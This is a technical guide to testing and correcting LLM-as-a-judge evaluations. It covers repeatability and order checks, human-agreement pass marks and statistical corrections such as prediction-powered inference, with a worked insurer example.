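The second column also assumes that people and the judge each favour the two answers equally often. This column may be closer to reality, because judges seldom call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. Either way, about half of the gap comes from the missing ties rather than chance.

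If the user cares only about comparisons with a clear winner, chance agreement is about 50%, so 85% agreement gives a κ of about 0.70. If the judge must also recognise when two answers are equally good, the lower figure applies.

Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues say they raise it and use this to explain the large gap on MT-Bench. Two raters who each use three labels equally often agree by chance a third of the time. If both give one label to 80% of the items and split the rest evenly between the other two, they agree by chance 66% of the time.

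The recommendation to report κ is still sound, but readers should check which comparisons each number covers before concluding that a judge is worse than its percentage agreement suggests.

### Repeated runs

Some tests need no human labels. The simplest is to give the judge exactly the same input several times.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on 50 comparisons, with a fixed model version and the temperature at 0. For 40 comparisons, all ten runs gave the same verdict. For the other ten, two runs picked at random disagreed about a third of the time. The same candidate won overall in every run.

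*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found more instability when comparing two closely matched models. A rerun changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Changing the judge moved the score by up to four points. Random changes tend to cancel out in an average, so they matter most when each verdict has its own consequence. The insurer's failure rate might barely change between two runs, even if a particular customer's reply gets through in one and not the other.

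Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two good answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. The judges were almost perfectly consistent on about half the questions. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

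These figures probably overstate the random variation. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers, so some changes may be order effects. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

A single verdict matched the majority of the 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% required the majority verdict from 11 runs. The study had no human labels for these questions, although Yagubyan describes the verdicts that differed from the majority as incorrect. Taking the majority of repeated runs gives a better estimate of the judge's usual verdict, but that verdict may be wrong.

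Checking that every verdict is usable should come before measuring repeatability. Yang and colleagues treat this as part of a judge's reliability, recording whether a program could read each verdict and what the program did when it couldn't. In the dental study, Gemma-4-31B-it failed to return 1.6% of its scores, mostly on longer prompts, and 8% of Qwen3.8-27B's scores were not on the scale it had been given. Rerunning the missing items produced the same failures. If a program silently counts missing verdicts as passes, the judge will seem more lenient than it is.

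### Swapped order

When the judge chooses between two outputs, the user can run each pair in both orders and count how many verdicts change. Randomising the order alone stops order bias from favouring one candidate on average, but individual verdicts still depend on which output came first.

A judge that grades one output at a time can have order effects too. Thakur and colleagues changed the order of the acceptable reference answers in the prompt. The larger judges kept their verdicts, while most of the smaller ones were more likely to change theirs. You can run the same test by reordering the criteria in a rubric or the worked examples in a prompt.

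### Reworded prompts and harmless edits

Yagubyan also compared two versions of the judges' prompt on ten questions. The judges' most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. But the new version added step-by-step instructions, so the comparison tested more than a change of wording. A fairer test would keep the instructions the same and replace only a few phrases.

The user can also alter the output in ways that shouldn't affect its grade, such as adding blank lines. Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, built a free tool that generates such tests. They used it to test four judges on school essays (PERSUADE), harmful content (HarmBench) and questions about security risks (FORTRESS). The table shows how often, on average, the judges gave the expected verdict.

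| Change to the output | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Three changes of layout | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | – | 63% | 50% |

The results for exact copies cast doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score to only 38% of the unaltered copies, so the low scores after layout changes are no evidence that layout was the cause. Paraphrased essays did better than exact copies. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than any layout change. Each set also had only about ten original examples.

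The tool compares each verdict with the expected one, which mixes the effect of the edit with errors the judge would have made anyway. A user can isolate the effect of the edit by comparing the judge's verdicts on the original and edited outputs. Repeated runs on the original show how many verdicts would have changed without any edit.

### Planted errors

A judge that ignored its input would pass all the tests above. Planting errors is a way to test whether the judge's verdict changes when it should. The tester takes an output that seems sound, adds a definite fault, such as the wrong refund period, and checks whether the judge now flags it.

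Testing a judge on obviously bad answers can be informative. Thakur and colleagues replaced every answer to their trivia questions with "Yes" or "Sure". Llama 2 70B accepted many of these, even though its verdicts on real answers agreed fairly well with people's. The researchers suspect that such judges graded the reference answer instead of the one they were given.

When a model inserts subtler faults, people need to check them. Dev and colleagues had a model insert violations into 16 records of agents' work, and people had to edit 14 of them before they were realistic and correct. Three judges then caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. With so few records, that difference could be due to chance.

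The dental study included a useful test by accident. One candidate reached its length limit in 35 responses, nearly all of which ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Four of the five judges lowered their average relevance scores for these responses by 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Granite-4.2-30B's average barely changed, from 0.992 to 0.979, which shows even without expert labels that it is unsuitable for grading relevance.

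### Why these checks can reject a judge but not approve one

If only one of two answers is correct and the judge changes its choice when their order changes, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong. The share of verdicts that change therefore limits how accurate the judge can be:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − (share of verdicts that change ÷ 2)

The table applies this to the JudgeBench results of Norman and colleagues.

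| Judge | Repeatability (α) | Verdicts changed by swapping | Highest possible accuracy | Measured agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 37% | 82% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 25% | 87% | 66% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 16% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 11% | 95% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2% | 99% | 96% |

If a job required 90% accuracy, the swap test alone would rule out Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It would not rule out MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-5.4, although neither reached 90%. GPT-5.4 was more repeatable than MiniMax M2.7 and less affected by order, yet it agreed with the labels less often. The repeatability and order checks set an upper limit on accuracy but no lower limit, because a judge can make the same mistake in every run and in both orders.

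Planted errors are limited in a different way, because they test a judge only on the faults somebody thought to plant. Natural errors can also be harder to catch than planted ones, as the tests of multi-step reasoning showed.

Comparing the judge with other judges doesn't solve this problem. DeShong and colleagues used the agreement between two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as a baseline for three local ones. Granite-4.2-30B fell below the baseline on six of seven criteria, and the researchers dropped it. The other two each matched the baseline on six criteria. But the baseline was low, with rank correlations of only 0.34 to 0.58 between the two commercial judges' scores.

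The judges also disagreed about invented facts. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged them in 39% of one candidate's responses, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged them in 19%. Across 400 responses from two candidates, GPT-6.1 Sol raised 39 flags that no other judge raised. These may be real errors that the others missed, or false alarms. DeShong and colleagues can't tell which, because no dental hygiene expert has graded the responses. They describe their procedure as a way to choose which judges are worth the experts' time, and they plan to have experts grade the responses without seeing the judges' scores.

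## Set the pass mark against human disagreement

Suppose a judge's κ against the insurer's claims handlers is 0.70. The insurer still has to decide whether that is good enough.

### Fixed labels for κ

Many papers use a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which a κ of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The insurer can't use these labels to decide whether to use the judge, because κ depends on the share of faulty outputs and the scale doesn't account for what an error costs.

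The scale also does not account for how closely qualified people agree on the task. A κ of 0.61 was about the human level in *PRBench* but would have been well below the human level of 0.80 in the psychosis study.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out that accuracy and F1 have no accepted pass mark either. Even a good expert disagrees with the majority of colleagues on some outputs, so 100% is unrealistic. A more natural standard is how well another qualified person would do in the judge's place.

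### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test. At least three people label the same outputs, and so does the judge.

1. Leave out one person. For each output, find the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the judge, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out. For numerical scores, use the typical distance from the others' scores instead.
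2. Give the judge a point if it matches the others at least as well as the person does, and give the person a point if the reverse is true. Both get a point for a tie. Call the judge's share of possible points ρ(judge) and the person's ρ(person).
3. Test whether ρ(judge) is greater than ρ(person) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every person, and correct the results for the number of tests.
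5. Compute the winning rate, ω, which is the share of people the judge beats. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Step 3 uses a paired t-test:

t = (d̄ − ε) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here d̄ is ρ(person) − ρ(judge), s is the standard deviation of the difference in points on each output, and n is the number of outputs. A more negative t is stronger evidence for the judge.

Step 4 uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th of *m* with

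(*k* ÷ *m*) × 0.05 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*)

The judge beats everyone up to the last p-value that is within its threshold.

As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The t-test needs at least 30 outputs per person, and they found that 50 to 100 were usually enough. Having many people label a few outputs each is not sufficient. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, which made the winning rate uninformative.

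### A worked example

Suppose three handlers, A, B and C, label 100 replies as faulty or sound, and about half are faulty. The handlers are experts, so ε is 0.2.

| Handler left out | Judge closer to the other two | Handler closer | Tie | ρ(judge) | ρ(handler) | p-value | Threshold | Judge beats handler? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 14 | 80 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.004 | 0.009 | Yes |
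| B | 4 | 14 | 82 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.009 | 0.018 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 14 | 85 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.030 | 0.027 | No |

For handler A, d̄ is 0.94 − 0.86 = 0.08 and s is 0.44, so t is (0.08 − 0.20) ÷ 0.044, or −2.7. The judge beats two of the three handlers, so its winning rate is 0.67 and it passes.

All three handlers matched their colleagues better than the judge did, so it passed only because of the allowance. If ε had been 0.1, the judge would have beaten none of them. In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. Anyone using the test should therefore choose ε before seeing the results. The rule of thumb gives experts the largest allowance because their time is expensive, even though mistakes in expert work are often expensive too.

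### Rare faults make the test too easy

The "handler closer" column is the same in every row because, with three handlers and a pass/fail question, a handler can do better than the judge only when the judge disagrees with all three. With an ε of 0.2, the judge can do this on about 13 replies in 100 and still pass.

Only 10% of the insurer's ordinary replies are faulty, so a judge that passed every reply would disagree with the handlers on at most ten in 100. It would therefore beat all three.

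Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which also affected their own results. In SummEval, the experts' majority consistency score was 5 for 89% of the summaries. Mistral 7B passed because it also gave mostly 5s, although its scores across all four criteria correlated at only 0.12 with people's.

To correct this, they weight each output by the inverse frequency of its majority label, so that the ten faulty replies together count as much as the 90 sound ones. If the handlers agree on every reply, the gap between them and the judge that passes everything rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the judge fails.

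An insurer with only one marine specialist can use another variant, which tests whether the judge's labels or the general handlers' labels are closer to the specialist's. But the judge will look good if the general handlers know little about marine insurance. It will also look good in the main test if the panel is weak, so Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting how well the people agreed with each other.

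### A version without a fixed panel

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed the need for the same people to label every output. Their test draws three human labels for each output and replaces one at random with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's α before and after the replacement. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence,

α(with judge) > α(people only) − 0.1 × (1 − α(people only))

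If human labellers reach an α of 0.60, α must stay at 0.56 or higher when the judge replaces one of them. Because α corrects for chance, a judge that marked every item as a pass would normally lower it much further and fail.

In simulations with 200 outputs, the test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20, Gemma 3 12B on 8 of 17, Qwen3-8B on 4 of 12 and Llama 3.1 8B on 2 of 12. These counts somewhat overstate how well the models did, because a model passed if any of up to five prompting methods did.

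### Judge's Verdict

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's scores could be told apart from those of a group of human raters. Three experts and 54 models scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with reference answers.

The models first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, which 36 achieved. The researchers then computed each model's average κ with the three experts. The experts' average κ with each other was 0.801. Finally, they computed

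z = (judge's κ − average human κ) ÷ standard deviation of the human κ values

A judge counted as "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z was above 1. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

| Models | Tested | Passed both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Open, about 14 billion parameters or fewer | 17 | 1 |
| Open, larger | 26 | 21 |
| Closed | 11 | 5 |

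Mistral NeMo 12B was the only small model to pass, with a κ of 0.774. Han and colleagues conclude that size does not determine how good a judge is, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 chat did both fail. Still, every other small model failed too, even with a reference answer for every question.

The word "substantial" also conveys little in these results, because it covers both Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.2 3B, which had a κ of 0.626 and a z of −7.4.

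The z-score is a questionable pass mark, however. A judge with a κ of 0.780 had a z-score of −0.04, which implies a human average of about 0.78, not 0.801. The researchers explain that the human average varies with the judge in the group, so judges do not all face the same standard. The standard deviation comes from only three experts and varies too. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o had almost the same κ (0.730 and 0.728), but their z-scores were −2.73 and −1.55. If the experts had all agreed equally closely, the standard deviation would have been near zero and hardly any judge could have counted as human-like.

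The simple difference in κ is easier to interpret. GPT-4o's κ was 0.07 below the experts', and whether that gap is acceptable depends on which errors GPT-4o made.

### When experts barely agree

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to choose the better of two research reports written by AI agents. To check the judge, they recruited 50 people with relevant postgraduate training and had five of them compare each of ten pairs of reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge tracks the experts' consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

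The evidence for this is weak, though it may be true. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. If all 50 experts had chosen at random, their expected agreement would have been 50%, with a standard error of about five points, so 58% is less than two standard errors above chance. The judge's 68% is better evidence that the experts shared some view of quality, because a judge would be expected to match random choices only half the time.

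A judge can also agree with experts more than they agree with each other by making fewer random mistakes. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it 70% of the time. Two experts then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a perfect judge agrees with an expert 70% of the time. On these assumptions, a judge with 68% agreement is right 95% of the time, although the confidence interval allows any accuracy from 60% to 100%.

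With two equally common choices, 58% agreement is a κ of about 0.16. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1. Replacing one person with the judge does little harm when agreement is that low, because the labels contain little information. The insurer should first find out why its handlers disagree. They may need a clearer rubric, or a "maybe" option if many replies have two defensible labels.

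### When people and the judge share an error

The figures in the last example could also arise without anyone assessing quality. Suppose 70% of the experts choose the longer report, and the judge always does. The experts would again agree with each other 58% of the time and with the judge 70% of the time.

Omar and colleagues name shared bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels. If the insurer changed its refund period last month and neither the handlers nor the judge knew, they could agree on every reply and still all be wrong about the refund period.

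Some of the test outputs should therefore have labels from another source. The insurer could include replies that led to a successful complaint, or refunds that a program can recalculate. Omar and colleagues had known correct labels for one dataset of everyday images. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate on it as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. People were 94% accurate on those images, so agreement with them was a good guide to the correct label. It may be a much poorer guide on difficult specialist work.

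### A decision rule fixed in advance

A judge that matches the handlers may still miss too many faults, if the handlers miss too many themselves. A judge that does slightly worse than they do may still be worth using. The insurer therefore also needs minimum values for sensitivity and specificity, based on what each kind of error costs:

minimum sensitivity = 1 − (acceptable loss from missed faults ÷ loss if the judge missed every fault)

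minimum specificity = 1 − (acceptable cost of false alarms ÷ cost if the judge flagged every sound output)

Suppose a faulty reply costs the insurer $60 to put right, and a false alarm costs $4 in a handler's time. With 1,000 faulty and 9,000 sound replies a month, missing every fault would cost $60,000, and flagging every sound reply would cost $36,000. If the insurer will accept monthly costs of $18,000 from missed faults and $3,600 from false alarms, the judge needs a sensitivity of at least 70% and a specificity of at least 90%.

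The insurer can check whether these minimums are realistic by comparing each handler's labels with those of the other two. If a typical handler catches only 65% of the faults the others identify, a judge is unlikely to reach 70% against the same labels. In that case, the insurer needs better labels or a different process.

Before it runs the judge on the test set, the insurer should write down:

- the two minimums;
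- the slices in which the judge must meet them;
- the requirement that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, and not just the measured value, reaches the minimum.

Calderon and colleagues likewise advise testing each domain separately. In their experiments, all the models passed when judging the colours of skin lesions but had trouble with their shapes.

Suppose the insurer names marine insurance as a slice and tests the judge on 240 faulty and 400 sound replies, with topics in their usual proportions.

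| | Faults caught | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Sound replies passed | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 194 of 240 | 81% (75–85%) | 383 of 400 | 96% (93–97%) |
| Marine | 18 of 40 | 45% (31–60%) | 57 of 60 | 95% (86–98%) |
| Everything else | 176 of 200 | 88% (83–92%) | 326 of 340 | 96% (93–98%) |

The judge fails on marine replies but passes overall, because those replies contain only a sixth of the faults. Even the upper end of the interval for its sensitivity on marine replies, 60%, is below the minimum of 70%, so more labels are very unlikely to change the result. Its specificity on marine replies is unproven, since the estimate of 95% is above the minimum but the interval extends below it, to 86%.

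Under the rule, the insurer can use the judge for everything except marine insurance, provided it can reliably identify marine replies and have people judge them. If it can't reliably identify them, it should reject the judge.

A judge would have to catch at least 34 of 40 faulty marine replies to meet the minimum sensitivity. A judge with a true sensitivity of 85% would catch fewer than 34 about two times in five, so the insurer should label more marine faults before testing a replacement.

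## Correct results for the judge's known errors

A judge that catches too few faults to screen replies can still help estimate how many are faulty, if someone has measured its error rates. For example, the judge in the earlier test on 200 replies caught 8 of the 20 faulty ones (a sensitivity of 40%) and passed 174 of the 180 sound ones (a specificity of 96.67%). Suppose it now flags 7% of the insurer's 10,000 replies for the month.

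### The error-rate correction

Collecting the terms that contain the true failure rate in the earlier formula for the flagged rate gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

The insurer can solve this for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected failure rate for the month is 0.0367 ÷ 0.3667, or 10%. The numerator is the flagged rate minus the 3.33% of replies that the judge would flag even if every reply were sound. Dividing by 0.3667 scales up the result, because the flagged rate rises by only 0.37 percentage points for each extra percentage point of true failures.

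Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to judges.

The corrected rate is much less certain than the flagged rate. Ten thousand verdicts fix the flagged rate to within half a point, but the sensitivity comes from only 20 faulty replies and could plausibly lie anywhere from 22% to 61%. At 22%, a flagged rate of 7% would mean that 20% of the replies are faulty. At 61%, it would mean 6%. The confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in both error rates. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

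[*F*(1 − *F*) ÷ *N* + *P*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) ÷ *n*₁ + (1 − *P*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) ÷ *n*₀] ÷ *J*²

where *F* is the flagged rate among *N* outputs, *P* is the corrected rate, *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity, *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of labelled faulty and sound outputs, and *J* is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The insurer's margin of error is 8.8 points. If it treated the error rates as exact, it would report a margin of 1.4 points, which is far too small.

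The formula divides by *J*², so the interval widens quickly as the judge gets weaker. In the table, only the sensitivity changes; the 200 labels and the specificity are the same as before, and the true rate is 10% throughout.

| Sensitivity | *J* | Margin of error on the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.77 | ±4 points |
| 40% | 0.37 | ±9 points |
| 20% | 0.17 | ±18 points |
| 10% | 0.07 | ±41 points |

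When *J* is zero, the judge flags faulty and sound outputs equally often, so the flagged rate is the same whatever the true rate is, and the formula divides by zero. When *J* is just above zero, small errors in the measured rates can push the corrected rate below 0% or above 100%.

If the insurer chose its 200 labelled replies at random, it could also ignore the judge and estimate the fault rate from the 20 faults among them. That gives 10% with a margin of 4.2 points, which is more precise than the corrected figure from this judge. According to a result that Lee and colleagues prove, when half the outputs are faulty, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to reach about 85% on both before the correction can give a more precise estimate than the labels alone, even with unlimited outputs to grade. When a tenth are faulty, the requirement rises to about 93%.

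None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The correction is more useful with an accurate judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a *J* of 0.84. The researchers then corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. To get a confidence interval, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, redrawing the papers and both error rates at random each time.

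### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, which statisticians introduced in 2023, skips the two error rates and measures how far the judge's average is from people's. Count a faulty output as 1 and a sound one as 0. Then

estimated rate = average judge verdict on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge verdict) on the labelled outputs

The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs whose failure rate the user wants to know. Among the insurer's 200 labelled replies, people found 20 faults and the judge flagged 14, so the average difference is 6 ÷ 200, or 3 percentage points. The judge flagged 7% of the other 9,800 replies, and adding the 3 points again gives an estimate of 10%.

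The method is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the labelled sample measures the judge's bias directly. Its variance is

variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ number of unlabelled outputs + variance of (human label − judge verdict) ÷ number of labelled outputs

The first part is tiny when the judge grades thousands of outputs. The second part depends on how much the judge's error varies from one output to the next. A constant error adds nothing to the second part, because the correction removes that error completely.

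The insurer's judge missed 12 faults and raised 6 false alarms, so the difference is 1 for 12 replies, −1 for 6 and 0 for the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.089, almost the same as the 0.090 for the human labels, so the margin of error is 4.2 points, the same as for the labels alone. As a rough guide, when faults are rare, this method helps only if there are fewer disagreements between the judge and people than faulty outputs.

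A tuned version, known as PPI++, gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimated rate = human failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled outputs − flagged rate on labelled outputs)

If the judge flags a larger share of the unlabelled replies than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably contained fewer faults than usual, so the estimated fault rate is adjusted upwards. A weight, λ, scales this adjustment. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With the best λ, the estimate's variance is no larger than it would be with the human labels alone, although a small sample may not be enough to estimate λ well. For the insurer, the best λ is about 0.5, which reduces the margin of error to 3.8 points.

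The gain from tuning depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for planning a study:

effective number of labels = *n* ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − *n* ÷ *N*)]

where *n* is the number of labelled outputs and *N* is the total. The insurer's judge has a ρ² of 0.19, so its 200 labels do the work of about 245. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% would have a ρ² of 0.51, and the same labels would do the work of nearly 400.

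| Method, with 200 random labels and 10,000 replies | Judge with 40% sensitivity | Judge with 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±8.8 points | ±4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.2 points | ±3.3 points |
| Tuned version | ±3.8 points | ±2.9 points |

Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests using a judge in this way only if ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.6. If ρ² is below 0.2, it is better to drop the judge and analyse the human labels alone. The user should label at least 30 outputs for each candidate, separate from those used to adjust the judge's prompt.

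### How the two methods compare in published studies

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that with a large random labelled sample, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. The tuned version has a smaller variance still, and with pass/fail labels no other method can improve on it.

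They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They kept the human labels for a random tenth of the votes (41 to 49 per pair of models) and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction, 35 to 44 points with prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 points with its tuned version.

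The tuned version did clearly better than the other corrections, but the human labels alone would have given intervals of at most about 26 points by the usual formula. The judges had a *J* of only 0.14 to 0.46, so they could add little information to those labels.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also used GPT-5.2 to estimate win rates, and the model's verdicts matched human preferences 68.34% of the time. If people and the judge each pick the first answer about half the time, that agreement gives a ρ² of 0.13 and would save about 13% of the human labels. The researchers trained a classifier to predict where the judge would agree with people, so that they could filter its verdicts.

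Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found better results in machine translation. They compared translation systems on six datasets where people had scored every output, so they could check each estimate against the full human result. Intervals from the raw scores of GEMBA, a language-model judge, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. After correction, they contained it about 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human labels alone.

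In a comparison of two systems, the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and judge score *differences*. People should therefore label both systems' outputs for the same inputs. Using different inputs for each system raised the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

A judge's scores still need correcting even when they agree well with people's. Arawjo used 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics. The average of six judges agreed fairly well with the raters on a labelled sample (weighted κ of 0.66), but a standard test on the judges' uncorrected scores showed a significant difference between topics (p ≈ 0.0002). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by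 0.06, and with hundreds of essays even biases this small can produce a significant result. After correction, the difference was no longer significant. When Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, choosing at random which essays to label, the corrected test showed a false difference in 3.7% of the runs.

The theory and these tests assume that earlier results don't influence the choice of what to label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind make that assumption, though some newer ones relax it. If the insurer labelled extra replies on whichever topic looked worst so far, the formulas above would no longer apply.

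### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the candidate, no correction of this kind can save more than half the human labels. It makes no difference how many outputs the judge grades. The proof assumes that:

- the labels and verdicts are both pass/fail;
- the labelled outputs are a random sample;
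- the method is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the prompt;
- the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate's outputs are.

Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method has a smaller variance than tuned prediction-powered inference, so the largest possible saving is ρ². They then show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the candidate.

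Suppose, for example, that a candidate gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong and the judge also makes 100 mistakes, all of them false alarms. The judge catches every fault, so its passes are always right, but only half of its 200 flags are. Its ρ² is 0.44, so it would save 44% of the labels. If faults were rarer and false alarms still equalled them in number, the saving would approach 50%. A judge that made as many mistakes but missed some faults would save less.

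The limit is a best case, and actual savings are usually smaller. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on knowledge questions and chat, adding pass/fail verdicts made a set of labels as useful as one at least twice its size only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the gain was larger and slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B as well. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the effective number of labels rarely rose by more than 50%, which saves a third of the labels. Those models are now old, but the proof of the limit doesn't depend on which model is the judge.

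A judge can exceed the limit if it is more accurate at grading than the candidate is at the task. If it makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, it can save at most three quarters of the labels, up from half. The judge with 80% sensitivity errs on 5.6% of replies while the candidate fails on 10%, so it could slightly more than halve the labelling. Even a small judge can have this advantage if it is given verified reference answers or if checking is much easier than answering. But newly released candidates, which people most want to evaluate, are often better than any available judge.

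### Old corrections on new material

Both methods depend on the labelled outputs being representative of the new ones, but they fail in different ways. Suppose the insurer applies its existing correction to a batch of specialist replies, 20% of which are faulty. The judge flags 10.7% of the batch if its error rates stay the same, but only 6.7% if its sensitivity has fallen to 20%.

| New batch | True rate | Flagged rate | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered inference |
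|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 10% | 7.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| More faults, same error rates | 20% | 10.7% | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| More faults, sensitivity down to 20% | 20% | 6.7% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

The error-rate correction stays accurate when only the failure rate changes. Prediction-powered inference gives a wrong estimate in that case because it still adds the old difference of 3 points. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason, since companies often label a test set once and then grade new batches for months.

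Neither method works after the drop in sensitivity. Correcting the flagged rate of 6.7% with the old figures gives 9.1%, which is less than half the true rate and makes the new batch seem slightly better than the old one. Having people label a random 100 of the specialist replies would be enough to reveal the problem. They would find about 20 faulty replies, which implies a true rate of roughly 13% to 29%.

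The same thing can happen when a company measures the judge's error rates on one candidate and applies them to another. Fiedler tested this on the biology questions where the judge had favoured the weaker model. The table shows the estimated lead of the better model, Gemma 3 12B, in percentage points.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
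| Error-rate correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Error-rate correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −64 to 53 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 6 to 24 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the reversal much worse, because the judge had caused the difference between them and the correction divided it by a small *J*. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Only prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead, and its interval still missed the true value. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* = 0.09). In such cases, Fiedler advises making weaker claims instead of looking for a better formula.

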